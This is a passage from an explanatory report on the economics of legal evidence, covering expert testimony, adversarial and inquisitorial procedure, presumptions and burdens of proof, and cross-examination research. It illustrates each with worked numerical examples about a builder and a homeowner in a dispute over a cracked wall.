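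Which procedure is better depends on how much the judge values accuracy compared with the cost of testimony. If he cares very little about accuracy, he should hear no one and award the average amount. If he cares a lot, he should summon someone to testify, which removes even the small errors that would remain if the parties stayed silent. In between, he usually does better to let the parties decide whether to testify, because they go to that expense only when the truth is far from what he expected.

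An exception arises when falsification makes up a large part of the cost and the judge starts out very uncertain. Suppose the amounts owed follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of €20,000. With the figures above, voluntary testimony costs about €5,100 per case on average, less than the €6,500 for summoning both parties. If the fixed cost falls to €500, voluntary testimony costs about €4,000 and summoning both parties costs €3,500. A judge who can choose between hearing both parties and hearing neither then does at least as well as he would by letting the parties decide whether to testify, however much he values accuracy.

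The model rather understates the risk of gaming. In it, the parties can distort the evidence as much as they are willing to pay for, but they never mislead a judge who hears them, because he knows exactly what distortion costs. With an engineer who exaggerates at half the usual price, the owner would claim €80,000 if she were summoned alone. A judge who still took off €10,000 would then award her €10,000 too much. An experienced firm is more likely to know such an engineer.

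Emons and Fluet (2007), in *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, examine two ways of reducing distortion when the judge decides whom to hear. He can commit to leaving some reports unread. The parties then gain less by exaggerating, but he has to award the average in the cases he leaves unread, and that may be wrong. He can also hear the parties one after the other. In the equilibrium they construct, both parties tell the truth, the first because an exaggerated claim would provoke the second into exaggerating too. In their later paper, they suggest that the best judge would choose case by case whether to refuse testimony, order it or leave it to the parties.

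### Who should hire the expert

*Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2015) compares experts hired by the parties with experts appointed by the judge, assuming that the parties can hide evidence but cannot alter it. Kim finds that the parties will sometimes pay for an expert when the judge would not, but that the judge decides more accurately when the same amount of advice reaches him directly.

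An example with invented numbers shows where both effects come from. Suppose the builder is blameless in 60% of cases, an expert finds usable evidence half the time, and that evidence points to the right side 80% of the time. Without an expert, the judge rules for the builder and is right 60% of the time. Hiring one expert raises this to 70%, a gain of 10 percentage points. The owner always loses if there is no evidence, but hiring an expert gives her a 22% chance of finding evidence in her favor. If an expert costs either of them the equivalent of 15 percentage points, the owner will hire one and the judge will not.

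The gap arises because the owner cares only about winning, while the judge must consider that an expert's evidence might lead him away from a correct decision. The owner's self-interest is useful here because her expert also raises the judge's accuracy to 70%.

If experts are cheap enough to consult two under either arrangement, the ranking changes. A judge who appoints both is right in about 76% of cases, while one who relies on the parties' experts is right in about 71%. The difference comes from cases in which the owner's expert finds nothing and the builder's expert finds evidence against the builder. The builder withholds that evidence, which a court-appointed expert would have reported, and the judge rules for him.

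American federal judges can already appoint their own experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but Kim notes that they have rarely done so, partly for fear of interfering with the adversarial process. Court-appointed experts are one of the easier parts of inquisitorial procedure to borrow, because the lawyers could still run the rest of the case.

### A sliding scale

Parisi treats the two systems as the ends of a scale. A share w of the decision rests on what the judge finds for himself, and the remaining 1 − w on a contest between the parties. Suppose the contest is over a prize V, which the parties divide in proportion to what they spend. If the owner spends E₁ and the builder E₂, the owner receives

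(1 − w)V × E₁/(E₁ + E₂)

from the contest. Each party keeps spending until one more euro brings in only one euro. At equilibrium they spend the same amount, which is (1 − w)V/4 each. If V is 100 and the judge finds nothing for himself, each spends 25, so together they use up half the prize. If half the decision rests on the judge's own findings, each spends 12.5.

Parisi's own formula is (1 − I)R/(4c), where I is the weight on the judge's findings, R is the award at stake in the parties' contest and c is the cost of a unit of effort. The simpler version sets R equal to V and c equal to 1. In the full model, R falls as the judge examines the parties' evidence more strictly, so closer scrutiny also reduces spending. Adding rivals increases spending. With four separate claimants to the same prize, total spending in a purely adversarial contest rises from half the prize to three-quarters.

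In this contest, each party gets half the contested amount, as they would if neither had spent anything, so a higher w looks like a pure saving. To find the best value of w, Parisi adds a benefit from the evidence that the parties' efforts bring to light, and the best system then usually lies between the extremes. In Demougin and Deffains's model of criminal courts, by contrast, a given level of justice always costs society less under the adversarial rule, although the inquisitorial rule may still be better because it lets the state control spending on investigation.

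Parisi's result about the best mix of adversarial and inquisitorial procedure assumes that judges search as hard as society would want, and he acknowledges that self-serving or poorly informed judges could make the best outcome unattainable. His model also gives the parties no way to influence what the judge finds. In practice, the more weight the decision gives to the judge's inspection, the more a builder, for example, gains by painting over a crack before the court's engineer arrives. Parties may therefore spend some of what they save on advocates to prepare for the inspection.

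### Experiments with the two procedures

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Vyborna and Dusek compared the two procedures in a laboratory experiment in 2000. In the adversarial version, a referee stayed passive while two parties developed and presented the facts. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses with a stake in the outcome. One party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and held information that would discredit him.

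When only Mr. Wrong knew about this information, the inquisitorial version revealed more and produced more accurate decisions. When his opponent, Mr. Right, had some idea of what it contained, the adversarial version did better on both counts. This fits the earlier point about the foundation record, which the owner can demand only if she knows enough to ask for it. It also suggests that the better procedure depends on what the opponent knows. A legislator choosing one procedure for all building disputes cannot predict that in each case.

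*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000) covers the disputes in which the decisive fact stayed hidden. Referees in the inquisitorial version still decided more accurately than those in the adversarial version, contrary to a prediction from Shin's model. The adversarial referees were more inclined to split the stake equally. An equal split limits the harm from a mistake, but it also gives the undeserving party half the stake, which may be all he hoped for.

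Another experiment, with 234 participants in Lausanne, tested a version of Parisi's sliding scale. In each round, one participant played a doctor and another a patient. The doctor could pay to be careful, which cut the chance of causing 100 units of harm from 50% to 10%. If they went to court, both chose how much to spend, and the side with the better case had a head start added to its spending. The side with the higher total won. The head start represented the judge's own findings and was worth 20 units in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one.

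| Result in Lausanne | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted spending per litigant | 40 | 15 |
| Actual spending, no settlement allowed | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Actual spending after settlement failed | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| Cases settled, where allowed | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Careful doctors, no settlement allowed | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| Careful doctors, settlement allowed | 50.2% | 56.8% |

The judge's involvement reduced spending, but by only half the predicted amount when settlement was not allowed. Participants spent more than the theory predicted under both systems, especially the inquisitorial one. The figures after failed settlements are harder to interpret because only the pairs who could not agree went to court, and these may have been the most combative. The effect on care is less certain. It was statistically significant in the simple comparison without settlement, but not when settlement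 was allowed or when the researchers accounted for how much care cost each doctor.

Verdicts were also more accurate in the inquisitorial version, as would be expected when the larger head start always went to the side that deserved to win. Participants played 40 rounds and spent less as they gained experience, and this trend did not differ significantly between the two systems. They could not hide anything from the judge or influence what he found, so the experiment could not show whether experienced parties would learn to do so.

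## Presumptions and the burden of proof

Adversarial and inquisitorial procedures both cost money, and either can leave the disputed facts unresolved. A presumption gives the judge a default answer when that happens. It can also end a dispute before anyone spends much, because a claimant with no evidence to rebut it has little reason to sue.

### Rebuttable presumptions, conclusive ones and fixed rules

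American courts presume that a letter reached its addressee, that a person missing without explanation for seven years is dead, and that whoever made a will was sane. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, explain these presumptions by saying that the presumed facts are almost always true. All three are rebuttable, so a recent letter from the missing person would defeat the presumption of death. If that presumption were conclusive, the court would not consider the letter.

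A fixed rule replaces the disputed question with an easier one. The ten-year limit on a French builder's liability depends on when the owner accepted the work, not on the depth of the foundations. A conclusive presumption has much the same effect. If a court conclusively presumed that builders cause cracks, builders would pay for every crack, whatever its cause.

Bernardo and Talley (1999), in *A Note on Presumptions with Sequential Litigation*, put presumptions of different strengths on one scale. If the owner presents an amount of evidence E and the builder an amount B, the owner's chance of winning is

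E / (E + bB),

where b is the weight the court gives the builder's evidence relative to hers. When b is 0, the presumption for the owner is conclusive. As b grows without limit, it becomes conclusive for the builder. If both present the same amount, the owner wins half the time when b is 1 and a quarter of the time when b is 3.

The ordinary burden of proof is a presumption of this kind. Parisi and Frezza note that making claimants prove negligence amounts to presuming that defendants were careful, and that some jurisdictions reverse this presumption for specific kinds of harm. One dispute can also contain several defaults. *Rules of Evidence in International Arbitration* (O'Malley 2012) discusses the UNCITRAL arbitration rules, under which each party must prove the facts it relies on. The owner would have to prove that the wall is cracked, and the builder that the neighbour dug a trench.

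### How sure the judge must be

Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to overcome a default. Suppose a wrong award costs three times as much as a wrong refusal, and the judge thinks the claim is good with probability p. If he awards, the expected cost of error is 3(1 − p). If he refuses, it is p. Awarding is at least as good when

3(1 − p) ≤ p, which means p ≥ 0.75.

In general, the threshold is the harm from a wrong award divided by the sum of the harms from a wrong award and a wrong denial. If both mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5, which is roughly the "preponderance of the evidence" standard in American civil cases. *Burden of Proof*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, compares the choice to a doctor's decision about whether to treat a patient, which depends on how likely the illness is and how much the treatment would help a sick patient and harm a healthy one.

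This calculation treats people's conduct before the dispute as fixed, but the threshold can change that conduct. Economists disagree about which threshold gives people the most reason to be careful. *Preponderance of Evidence* finds that the ordinary civil standard does, even when the parties distort evidence. Deffains and Fluet (2012) find that a stricter standard does, in a model where people have moral and social motives as well as legal ones.

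### Silence and forgery

In a hypothetical set of 100 claims by owners, 50 are good. The best proof is a dated photograph showing that the crack was there before the neighbour dug his trench. Owners with good claims have one 80% of the time, and owners with bad claims never do. If an owner produces no photograph, her claim is one of 10 good ones or 50 bad ones, so it is good with probability 1/6. The judge should refuse it, because 1/6 is far below the 0.75 threshold.

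Suppose that 20% of the owners with bad claims can forge the date. The judge sees 40 real photographs and 10 forged ones, so a claim with a photograph is good with probability 0.80 and still meets the threshold. If half of the owners with bad claims can forge it, there are 25 forgeries, the probability falls to about 0.62, and the judge should refuse everyone. In the table, a wrong refusal counts as 1 and a wrong award as 3.

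| Bad claimants who forge | Claim with photograph is good | Claim without one is good | Cost of errors if photographs win | Cost if the judge refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.17 | 10 | 50 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 40 | 50 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 85 | 50 |

As forgery spreads, silence becomes slightly weaker evidence against a claimant, because fewer bad claimants are silent. The last row also shows why the weights matter. A judge who accepts photographs there still decides 65 cases correctly, compared with 50 if he refuses everyone, but 25 of his 35 mistakes are of the more serious kind.

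If more than about 27% of bad claimants are able to forge photographs, a judge who understands the situation gains nothing from looking at them. Too many people would forge if he always accepted photographs, but if he always refused them, nobody would bother to forge and photographs would become trustworthy again. When forging takes a little effort, in equilibrium about 27% of bad claimants forge and the judge accepts only some photographs, so owners with genuine ones sometimes lose. Accepting and refusing then lead to equal losses for him, so his total loss from errors is 50, the same as if he had never looked.

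The proportion of good claims can change too. If the forgers' success attracted another 50 bad claims, a claim with a photograph would have a 0.67 probability of being good, even if the share of forgers stayed at 20%.

### Who should have to prove it

When neither side proves anything, an arbitrator who has placed the burden of proof well can still learn something from which side was expected to provide proof. In Shin's model, this is why hearing self-interested parties works better than an investigation by an arbitrator who is on average as well informed as they are.

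In a simplified example, the builder is at fault half the time. He has conclusive evidence of the cause with probability 0.8 and the owner has it with probability 0.2, but each discloses it only if it helps their own case. An investigating arbitrator would find the evidence with probability 0.5, the average of the two. He would decide correctly whenever he found it and half the time when he didn't, so he would be right 75% of the time overall.

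An arbitrator who hears the parties can rule against the builder whenever both are silent, because a blameless builder would usually have proved that he was not at fault. The arbitrator is then right 90% of the time and wrong only when the builder is blameless but has no evidence. If the arbitrator puts the burden of proof on the owner instead, he is right only 60% of the time, which is worse than investigating.

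Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns from a party's information, meaning that extra information helps the arbitrator most when it goes to the party who already has more. There are no such increasing returns when the arbitrator investigates. In the example, raising the builder's chance of having evidence from 0.8 to 0.9 raises accuracy to 95%, while raising the owner's from 0.2 to 0.3 adds nothing. If both parties had evidence with probability 0.5, however, this simplified contest would be no more accurate than the investigation.

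The arbitrator must therefore know which party is better informed and be willing to rule against it. Block and Parker's adversarial referees often split the stake instead, which may be why they did worse than Shin's model predicts. A builder can also get the burden moved to the owner by convincingly claiming that he rarely keeps records.

Hay and Spier give a different reason for placing the burden carefully. In their model both parties know what the evidence shows and can afford to present it. The party with the burden presents it only if it is favourable, and the other party never presents anything. The right side wins wherever the burden falls, so only the cost differs. The claimant should have the burden if

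P(fault) × claimant's cost of proof < P(no fault) × defendant's cost of proof.

Suppose proof would cost the owner €6,000 and the builder €2,000, and that builders are at fault in 30% of disputes. The expected cost is €1,800 with the burden on the owner (30% of €6,000) and €1,400 with the burden on the builder (70% of €2,000), so the builder should bear it. If builders were at fault in only 20% of disputes, the figures would be €1,200 and €1,600, and the owner should bear the burden even though proof costs her more. Letting her demand the builder's files doesn't remove the difference in their costs, because she may have to search through many irrelevant documents to find one useful page.

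The same reasoning explains several exceptions to the rule that claimants bear the burden of proof. When a surgeon leaves an instrument inside a patient, American courts can require the surgeon to show that he was careful, because a careful surgeon almost never makes that mistake. Taxpayers usually have to prove their case against the US tax authority, even when the authority brings the claim, because the taxpayers have the relevant records.

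Hay and Spier also compare these rules with an investigation by the court. A claimant who knows what the evidence shows will pay for proof only when it supports her, but the court doesn't know, so it has to pay for an investigation in every case. At a 30% fault rate, an investigation would have to cost less than €1,800 to be cheaper than putting the burden on the owner.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, judges burdens of proof by how they affect behaviour and reaches a very different answer. When the issue is how one party behaved, he finds that putting the burden on the other party gives the first the strongest incentive to behave well. In a dispute about careless building work, the owner would therefore bear the burden, even if the builder has all the records. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2024), in *Presumption of Negligence*, add that a presumption affects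 how much parties invest in evidence. For example, a builder who must prove he took care has a good reason to photograph every foundation before he pours the concrete.

### Conduct before the dispute

Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2000), in *A Theory of Legal Presumptions*, ask how a presumption changes behaviour before anything goes wrong. In their model, a presumption strongly in the defendant's favour prevents lawsuits but encourages carelessness, while one strongly in the claimant's favour prevents carelessness but encourages lawsuits. With a moderate presumption, some defendants are careless and some claimants sue. The best strength depends on how much care matters, what it costs to sue, and how much more easily careful people can defend themselves than careless ones.

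Invented numbers can illustrate Bernardo and Talley's version, in which the claimant presents her evidence first. A careful builder's wall stays sound 90% of the time and a careless builder's 10%. Care costs the builder 20, filing a lawsuit costs the owner 10, and damages are 100. Each unit of evidence costs the owner or a careful builder 1, but it costs a careless builder 2 because he has to search harder for helpful evidence, coach witnesses or even bribe them.

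| Weight on builder's evidence (b) | Careful builders | Walls that crack | Owners of cracked walls who sue | Lawsuits per 100 houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| 3 | 97% | 13% | 54% | 7 |
| 4 | 84% | 23% | 61% | 14 |
| 6 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0 |

When the weight rises from 3 to 4, lawsuits double even though the law favours owners less. More builders are careless at the higher weight, so an owner with a cracked wall has more reason to suspect that her builder was careless. A legislator who strengthened the presumption for builders to reduce lawsuits could easily cause more of them.

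Verdicts at a weight of 3 are not very accurate. Even a careless builder wins about three-quarters of the cases against him. Almost all builders are still careful, because careless work makes a lawsuit far more likely and they want to avoid the whole expense of one.

All of this depends on bad evidence being expensive. A presumption that worked well for years could fail without any change in the law if the building trade learned to produce such evidence cheaply. If a careless builder's evidence cost almost as little as a careful one's, then at weights of 3 and 4 owners would have nothing to gain from suing and builders would have no reason to take care.

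### Rules of persuasion fixed in advance

A judge can also announce beforehand what will persuade him. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a speaker who knows two facts that together determine whether a request is justified, and a listener who can check only one of them. The listener wants the rule that makes mistakes least likely, given that the speaker will say whatever gets the request accepted.

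For example, an owner asks the court to order a complete rebuild. Damage to each of two walls is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a rebuild is justified if the two figures add up to at least 1. The court can afford to test only one wall. If its engineer picks a wall at random and the court orders a rebuild whenever that wall's figure is at least 1/2, the court is wrong a quarter of the time.

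If the owner picks the wall instead, she will pick the worse one. With a limit of 1/2, the court is again wrong a quarter of the time, now always in her favour. If it raises the limit to 2/3, it is wrong only one time in six. The stricter rule thus makes use of the owner's self-interest, because the court can infer from her choice that the other wall is in better condition.

The court also has no reason to break this rule later. If the owner shows a wall with damage of exactly 2/3, the other wall's figure lies somewhere between 0 and 2/3. The rebuild is justified if that figure is at least 1/3, which has an even chance of being true. If the wall shown has a higher figure, the rebuild is more likely than not to be justified. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) shows that the listener (here, the court) has no reason to break any optimal rule in its model,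 and never needs to randomise.

Fixed rules are more vulnerable when speakers can lie. In *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein 2012), the listener publishes a set of conditions, and the speaker then describes himself, truthfully or not, in a way that satisfies them. The model's agents have a limited ability to reason, so such a rule will presumably protect the listener less against a firm that has dealt with the conditions many times, or has paid someone to work out which false description satisfies them.

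### How parties game a default

The easiest way to exploit a favourable default is to say nothing. In Hay and Spier's model, a builder who doesn't have the burden of proof stays silent whether his records are good or bad. The judge therefore learns nothing from his silence, but would learn something if a builder who had the burden stayed silent. Che and Severinov (2017), in *Disclosure and Legal Advice*, find that a lawyer's advice makes no difference if lawyers always disclose everything favourable. Advice can help a client if it is costly, or if the lawyer can credibly advise him to withhold some favourable evidence. Withholding it may help because the judge then has an innocent explanation for silence.

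If the court instead presumes that the builder is at fault, a blameless builder who must spend €2,000 to prove his innocence will pay almost that much to settle, so an owner with no case may sue anyway.

Defendants can also raise extra defences. Stein and De Mot, in *Talking Points*, point out that a claimant must defeat every defence, while the defendant needs only one to succeed. If a court wrongly accepts each of three bad defences 10% of the time, an owner with a good claim wins only 73% of the time. The builder therefore benefits from raising two extra defences, even if neither has merit.

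Destroying records helps a party when the other side needs them to prove its case. Suppose builders are at fault in 50 of 100 disputes and the owner must prove it from the builder's own records. Damp has destroyed the records of 5 builders who are at fault and 5 who are not, and another 20 builders at fault burn theirs. Owners then wrongly lose 25 cases. Of the 30 builders without records, 25 (83%) are at fault, so the court can justify ruling against any builder who has none.

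Burning records would then achieve nothing, so suppose the builders stop. Only the 10 records lost to damp are still missing, and half of those belonged to blameless builders, so the probability of fault in these cases falls to 0.5, below the threshold of 0.75. A judge looking at one of these cases alone would want to excuse the builder, but if judges did that regularly, the burning would start again. Keeping the presumption leads to a loss of 15, from five wrong awards at 3 each, while abandoning it leads to a loss of 25. A court can get the smaller loss only by committing to a rule that will look too harsh in individual cases.

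Hay and Spier mention a real presumption based on similar reasoning. In 1979 a Michigan court presumed that hit-and-run drivers had been negligent, on the ground that only a negligent driver would risk prison by fleeing.

Parties can also arrange their conduct to fall just inside a safe category. Suppose a builder is presumed careful if his foundations are at least 60 centimetres deep. Before this rule, all 50 careful builders in a town dig that deep, but only 10 of the 50 careless ones do, so depth is a fairly good sign of care. After the rule, the other 40 careless builders dig exactly 60 centimetres and save money on the concrete. Their deeper foundations are an improvement, but depth no longer distinguishes them from careful builders.

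Company directors can also game a presumption. The business judgment rule, one of the applications Bernardo and colleagues discuss, presumes that directors made a decision on an informed basis and in good faith. A board that has already made up its mind can still commission a report and record a long discussion so that the decision looks informed.

### When to rely on the default alone

A hearing is worth holding only if it prevents more harm than it costs. In the builders example from the start of this report, half of the builders are at fault, so refusing every claim produces 50 wrong refusals. The following results use the earlier figures to compare this with the checklist and the two-sided hearing, assuming that a wrong refusal costs €10,000 and a wrong award €30,000.

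| Procedure | Cost of errors per 100 claims | Most that a hearing or inspection is worth, per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every claim | €500,000 | – |
| Inspection, builders new to it | €200,000 | €3,000 |
| Inspection, builders experienced | €450,000 | €500 |
| Two-sided hearing, only builders experienced | €500,000 | Nothing |
| Two-sided hearing, both sides experienced | €400,000 | €1,000 |

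A €2,000 inspection is worth the money in the first year, but not once the builders know the checklist. A two-sided hearing is worthwhile only if it is cheap and the owners' advocates are as good as the builders'. If neither the inspection nor the hearing is worthwhile, refusing every claim is the best of these options, though it is unfair to the 50 owners who deserve to win.

These figures make the default look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out its effect on how builders behave. If owners could never win, more builders would cut corners. If that raised the number of good claims to 80 in every 100, refusing them all would cost €800,000, while granting them all would cost €600,000. A fixed default is therefore safest where people can't easily adjust their conduct to it. The presumption that someone missing for seven years is dead is fairly safe in this respect, because few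 people disappear in order to benefit from it. Builders can adjust more easily, since they can find out who will have to prove what before deciding how deep to dig.

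## Cross-examination and the prepared witness

An owner who must prove that her wall cracked before the neighbour dug his trench may have no dated photograph, only a friend who says she saw the crack. The judge must then decide whether to believe the friend. Common-law trials usually test such evidence by cross-examination, in which the other side's lawyer questions the witness after she has given her evidence. The side that called her can then question her again, which lawyers call re-examination or redirect examination.

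The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Fluet and Lanzi point out in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (2026) that he soon added that a lawyer can also use it to make the truth look false. Langbein, who defended German civil procedure, thought the praise was an article of faith.

### The same questions to two witnesses

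A cross-examiner tries to find out whether the witness could see what she describes, how well she remembers it, whether her accounts agree and whether she has a motive to lie. Most of the questions are leading, meaning they suggest the answer the lawyer wants. According to *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), a review of research on child witnesses, lawyers ask leading questions because open ones such as "What happened?" let the witness add something that hurts the lawyer's case, even though open questions tend to produce the most accurate answers.

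Suppose the builder's lawyer asks the owner's friend five leading questions. She gives the answer he wants each time, whether or not she is lying.

| Question | If she invented the sighting | If she saw the crack |
|---|---|---|
| "It was getting dark, wasn't it?" | She agrees because she has no idea what the light was like | It was dusk, though still light enough to see |
| "You can't say which day it was, can you?" | There was no such day | She had no reason to note the date |
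| "You told the insurer it was April, not March, didn't you?" | She has lost track of her story | She gave the insurer a rough guess |
| "You and the owner are old friends, aren't you?" | That is why she is lying | That is why she was in the garden |
| "So you can't be sure the crack was there before the trench, can you?" | She sees a way out and takes it | She has begun to doubt herself |

The cross-examining lawyer could learn more by asking which way the crack ran, but he has little reason to risk it, because a good answer would help the owner. In re-examination, the owner's lawyer can ask how her friend knows the trench came later. An honest friend might say that she was hanging out washing on a line that stood where the trench is now. A liar could invent the washing line, but the judge could check whether there had ever been one.

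Leading questions work much better when the lawyer has evidence of his own. If he says "You were standing by the kitchen door, weren't you?" and the friend agrees, he can produce a photograph showing that a shed hides the wall from that door. This would catch a liar who was making up the details as she went along. It could also catch an honest witness who had stood somewhere else and agreed only because the lawyer sounded sure.

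### Why re-examination matters

Fluet and Lanzi treat cross-examination as a test of whether a party has hidden evidence. Their main numerical example fits the dispute about the wall. The owner has the burden of proof, and her claim is valid half the time. Every dispute has a survey of the wall, and 70% of the time the survey favours the party who is in the right. Half of all disputes also have a soil report that settles the question. Either party can pay to look for this evidence and finds all of it or none. Neither can forge evidence, but an owner with a favourable survey and an unfavourable soil report will show only the survey.

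If the builder hasn't found the soil report, his lawyer can still question the owner. Owners who are hiding a report tend to give more suspicious answers, but some honest owners sound suspicious too. The lawyer chooses questions that make as many owners as possible "fail", meaning the judge suspects them strongly enough to rule for the builder. In the table, an honest owner is one who has shown everything she found.

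| | No questioning | Cross-examination only | Cross-examination and re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest owners who fail | – | 44% | 5% |
| Owners hiding a report who fail | – | 85% | 55% |
| Owner's chance of finding the evidence | 86% | 79% | 84% |
| Builder's chance of finding it | 50% | 31% | 41% |
| Correct decisions | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

Cross-examination alone does so badly because it defeats as many owners who deserve to win as owners who deserve to lose. In 1,000 disputes in which the owner has found the evidence, the figures in the middle column imply that about 302 owners show only a favourable survey. Of these, 250 have nothing else to show and 52 are hiding a soil report. Without cross-examination, the judge would rule for all 302 and be wrong about 127. Under cross-examination, 110 of the 250 honest owners and 44 of the 52 hiding a report fail. Half of those 154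 owners deserved to win, so the judge avoids 77 wrong awards but makes 77 wrong refusals, and is still wrong 127 times.

The balance is exact because the lawyer targets more owners until the judge is only just willing to rule against those he targets. Cross-examination would change who suffers from the errors but not how many there are if both sides searched for evidence as hard as they do without it. But they search less, and accuracy falls to 73.7%. The builder can attack the survey instead of looking for the soil report, and the owner has less to gain from evidence that questioning may discredit.

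Re-examination restricts how wide the lawyer can cast the net. Let α be the share of honest owners who fail and β the share of owners hiding a report who fail. The judge will rule against those who fail only if

β/α ≥ K,

where K depends on how many owners are likely to be hiding something. In the middle column K is about 1.9, which is also 0.85 divided by 0.44. A cross-examiner who has the last word needs to reach K only on average, so he can mix mildly suspicious answers with damning ones. If the owner's lawyer can ask a further question, he will separate the two, and the judge will disregard the mild ones. The cross-examiner can then rely only on answers that are damning enough by themselves. Mathematically, he stops where the slope dβ/dα has fallen to K, instead of continuing until the average has. More owners with something to hide now escape, but far fewer honest ones fail.

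Fluet and Lanzi show that the outcome is the same as if the judge had asked the questions impartially, with the same limits on what questioning can uncover. Court-led questioning could therefore replace re-examination. Under a proposal with a similar aim for hearings about sexual assault on American college campuses, accused students would have submitted their questions to a neutral examiner, who would have asked the witness the most useful ones.

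Even with re-examination, accuracy can be lower than with no questioning. In a second example, where suspicious answers are easier to obtain, 71.7% of decisions are correct with cross-examination alone and 76.0% with re-examination, compared with 76.8% with no questioning. The model assumes that the judge knows how often honest people fail. If he underestimated this, the lawyer could ask questions that even more people fail, and there would be more errors than in these examples.

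### Witnesses who give up correct answers

Psychologists have studied how honest witnesses respond to cross-examination by staging events and then cross-examining people about them. In 2003 Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne published an experiment in which they took children aged five and six on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the children to describe the visit and then asked four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of this interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether right or wrong. A child who said she had tried on handcuffs might hear that somebody had told her to say so.

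According to Zajac and colleagues, 85% of the children changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They gave up correct answers as readily as incorrect ones, and ended up no more accurate than if they had guessed. Children aged nine and ten did better in a later version. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still changed 43% of their correct answers.

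Children sometimes change their answers because an adult asks again. To measure this, O'Neill and Zajac cross-examined some children and asked others the original simple questions again. Accuracy fell in both groups, but by several times as much after cross-examination. In another experiment, children did as badly when cross-examined within three days of the first interview as when cross-examined eight months later, so forgetting was probably not the main cause of the drop.

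In the same experiment, a different adult repeated the simple questions a week after the cross-examination, and the children answered as accurately as they had at first. They had apparently given in to the interviewer but still remembered what had happened, so re-examination could recover much of what they knew. But this adult had been with them at the original event, which may have made it easier to tell the truth. Zajac and colleagues also found that lawyers in real trials don't always re-examine a child, even one who has withdrawn an allegation.

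Adults also change correct answers under cross-examination. *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (Valentine and Maras, 2011) tested people who had watched a film of a staged crime. Half of them had picked up false details from another participant. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined everyone after being told that his client would benefit if they changed their evidence on four points. Of the witnesses, 73% changed their evidence on at least one of these points, though none did so on all four, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26%. Afterwards, the witnesses who had picked up false details were as accurate as the others, and both groups had changed right answers as well as wrong ones.

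Psychologists at the University of Warwick later compared different kinds of question in an online experiment. The 151 adults they cross-examined changed 53% of their wrong answers but only 32% of their right ones. Accuracy still fell, because most of the first answers had been right. Participants gave up 724 correct answers and corrected 369 mistakes. At these rates, cross-examination makes a witness more accurate only if fewer than about 62% of her first answers were right.

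Most of the drop in accuracy came from questions containing negatives, such as "Is it not right that the lockers were blue?" Some participants seem to have remembered the colour but been unsure whether to answer yes or no. Leading questions did not reduce accuracy, but participants answered on a screen with no time limit, and a lawyer in court would probably have put more pressure on them.

These results don't prove that judges decide worse after cross-examination, because a judge may see that a witness has given in under pressure. In one experiment that Zajac and colleagues review, mock jurors watched a child withdraw an allegation of abuse. The withdrawal reduced convictions only when the lawyer had used questions suited to the child's age. In another experiment, mock jurors worked out what had happened more accurately from cross-examination than from the first round of questions.

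In a less encouraging experiment, 128 people watched eyewitnesses testify about identifying a suspect. Some of the eyewitnesses had heard before testifying that they had picked the right person. Under cross-examination, most of these witnesses admitted that this might have influenced their memories. Viewers who saw the cross-examination were still no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

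### Preparing a witness and coaching one

A witness who knows what to expect from cross-examination may be less likely to abandon a correct answer. Courts in many countries offer children preparation, but Zajac and colleagues found that it mostly covers the courtroom and its procedures and largely neglects the kinds of questions asked in cross-examination. Practice answering such questions, followed by feedback, can make children's answers more consistent, according to *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*.

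That study looked at how children used interview rules, such as correcting an interviewer who gets something wrong. The children's accuracy was 85% when the interviewer asked appropriate questions and 59% when the questions were suggestive. Under suggestive questioning, children who corrected the interviewer more often were more accurate, while those who more often gave answers like "I don't know" were less accurate. It therefore seems worth teaching children that they can contradict a lawyer as well as admit uncertainty. But a child with a clear memory may also find it easier to contradict an adult, so the correcting may not have caused all of the difference.

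This kind of preparation doesn't tell a witness what to say about the event. The owner's lawyer could tell the friend that she may ask him or the builder's lawyer to rephrase a question, and that she doesn't have to agree with a statement just because it sounds confident. But if he told her that the neighbour dug the trench in April and that it would help if she remembered seeing the crack in March, he would be coaching her.

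Rehearsal is harder to classify. A lawyer might take the friend through her real evidence ten times without suggesting any answers. Going over a memory repeatedly makes people more confident in it, whether or not it is accurate. The Warwick participants were less likely to change answers they had felt confident about. So rehearsal could protect a true account from unfair questions and make an honest mistake harder to expose.

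England and the United States set different limits on how lawyers may prepare witnesses. In *R v Momodou* (2005), the Court of Appeal for England and Wales ruled that nobody may train or coach a witness for a criminal trial. Witnesses may learn about the layout of the court, the likely order of events and what each participant does. The professional rules for barristers also forbid them to rehearse evidence with a witness. American lawyers may rehearse the actual testimony, including a mock cross-examination, and may suggest clearer wording, but they may not help a witness to testify falsely. The American rule protects honest witnesses better against confusing questions. It also gives lawyers more opportunities to influence what witnesses say, and the other side can rarely find out what happened in the rehearsal.

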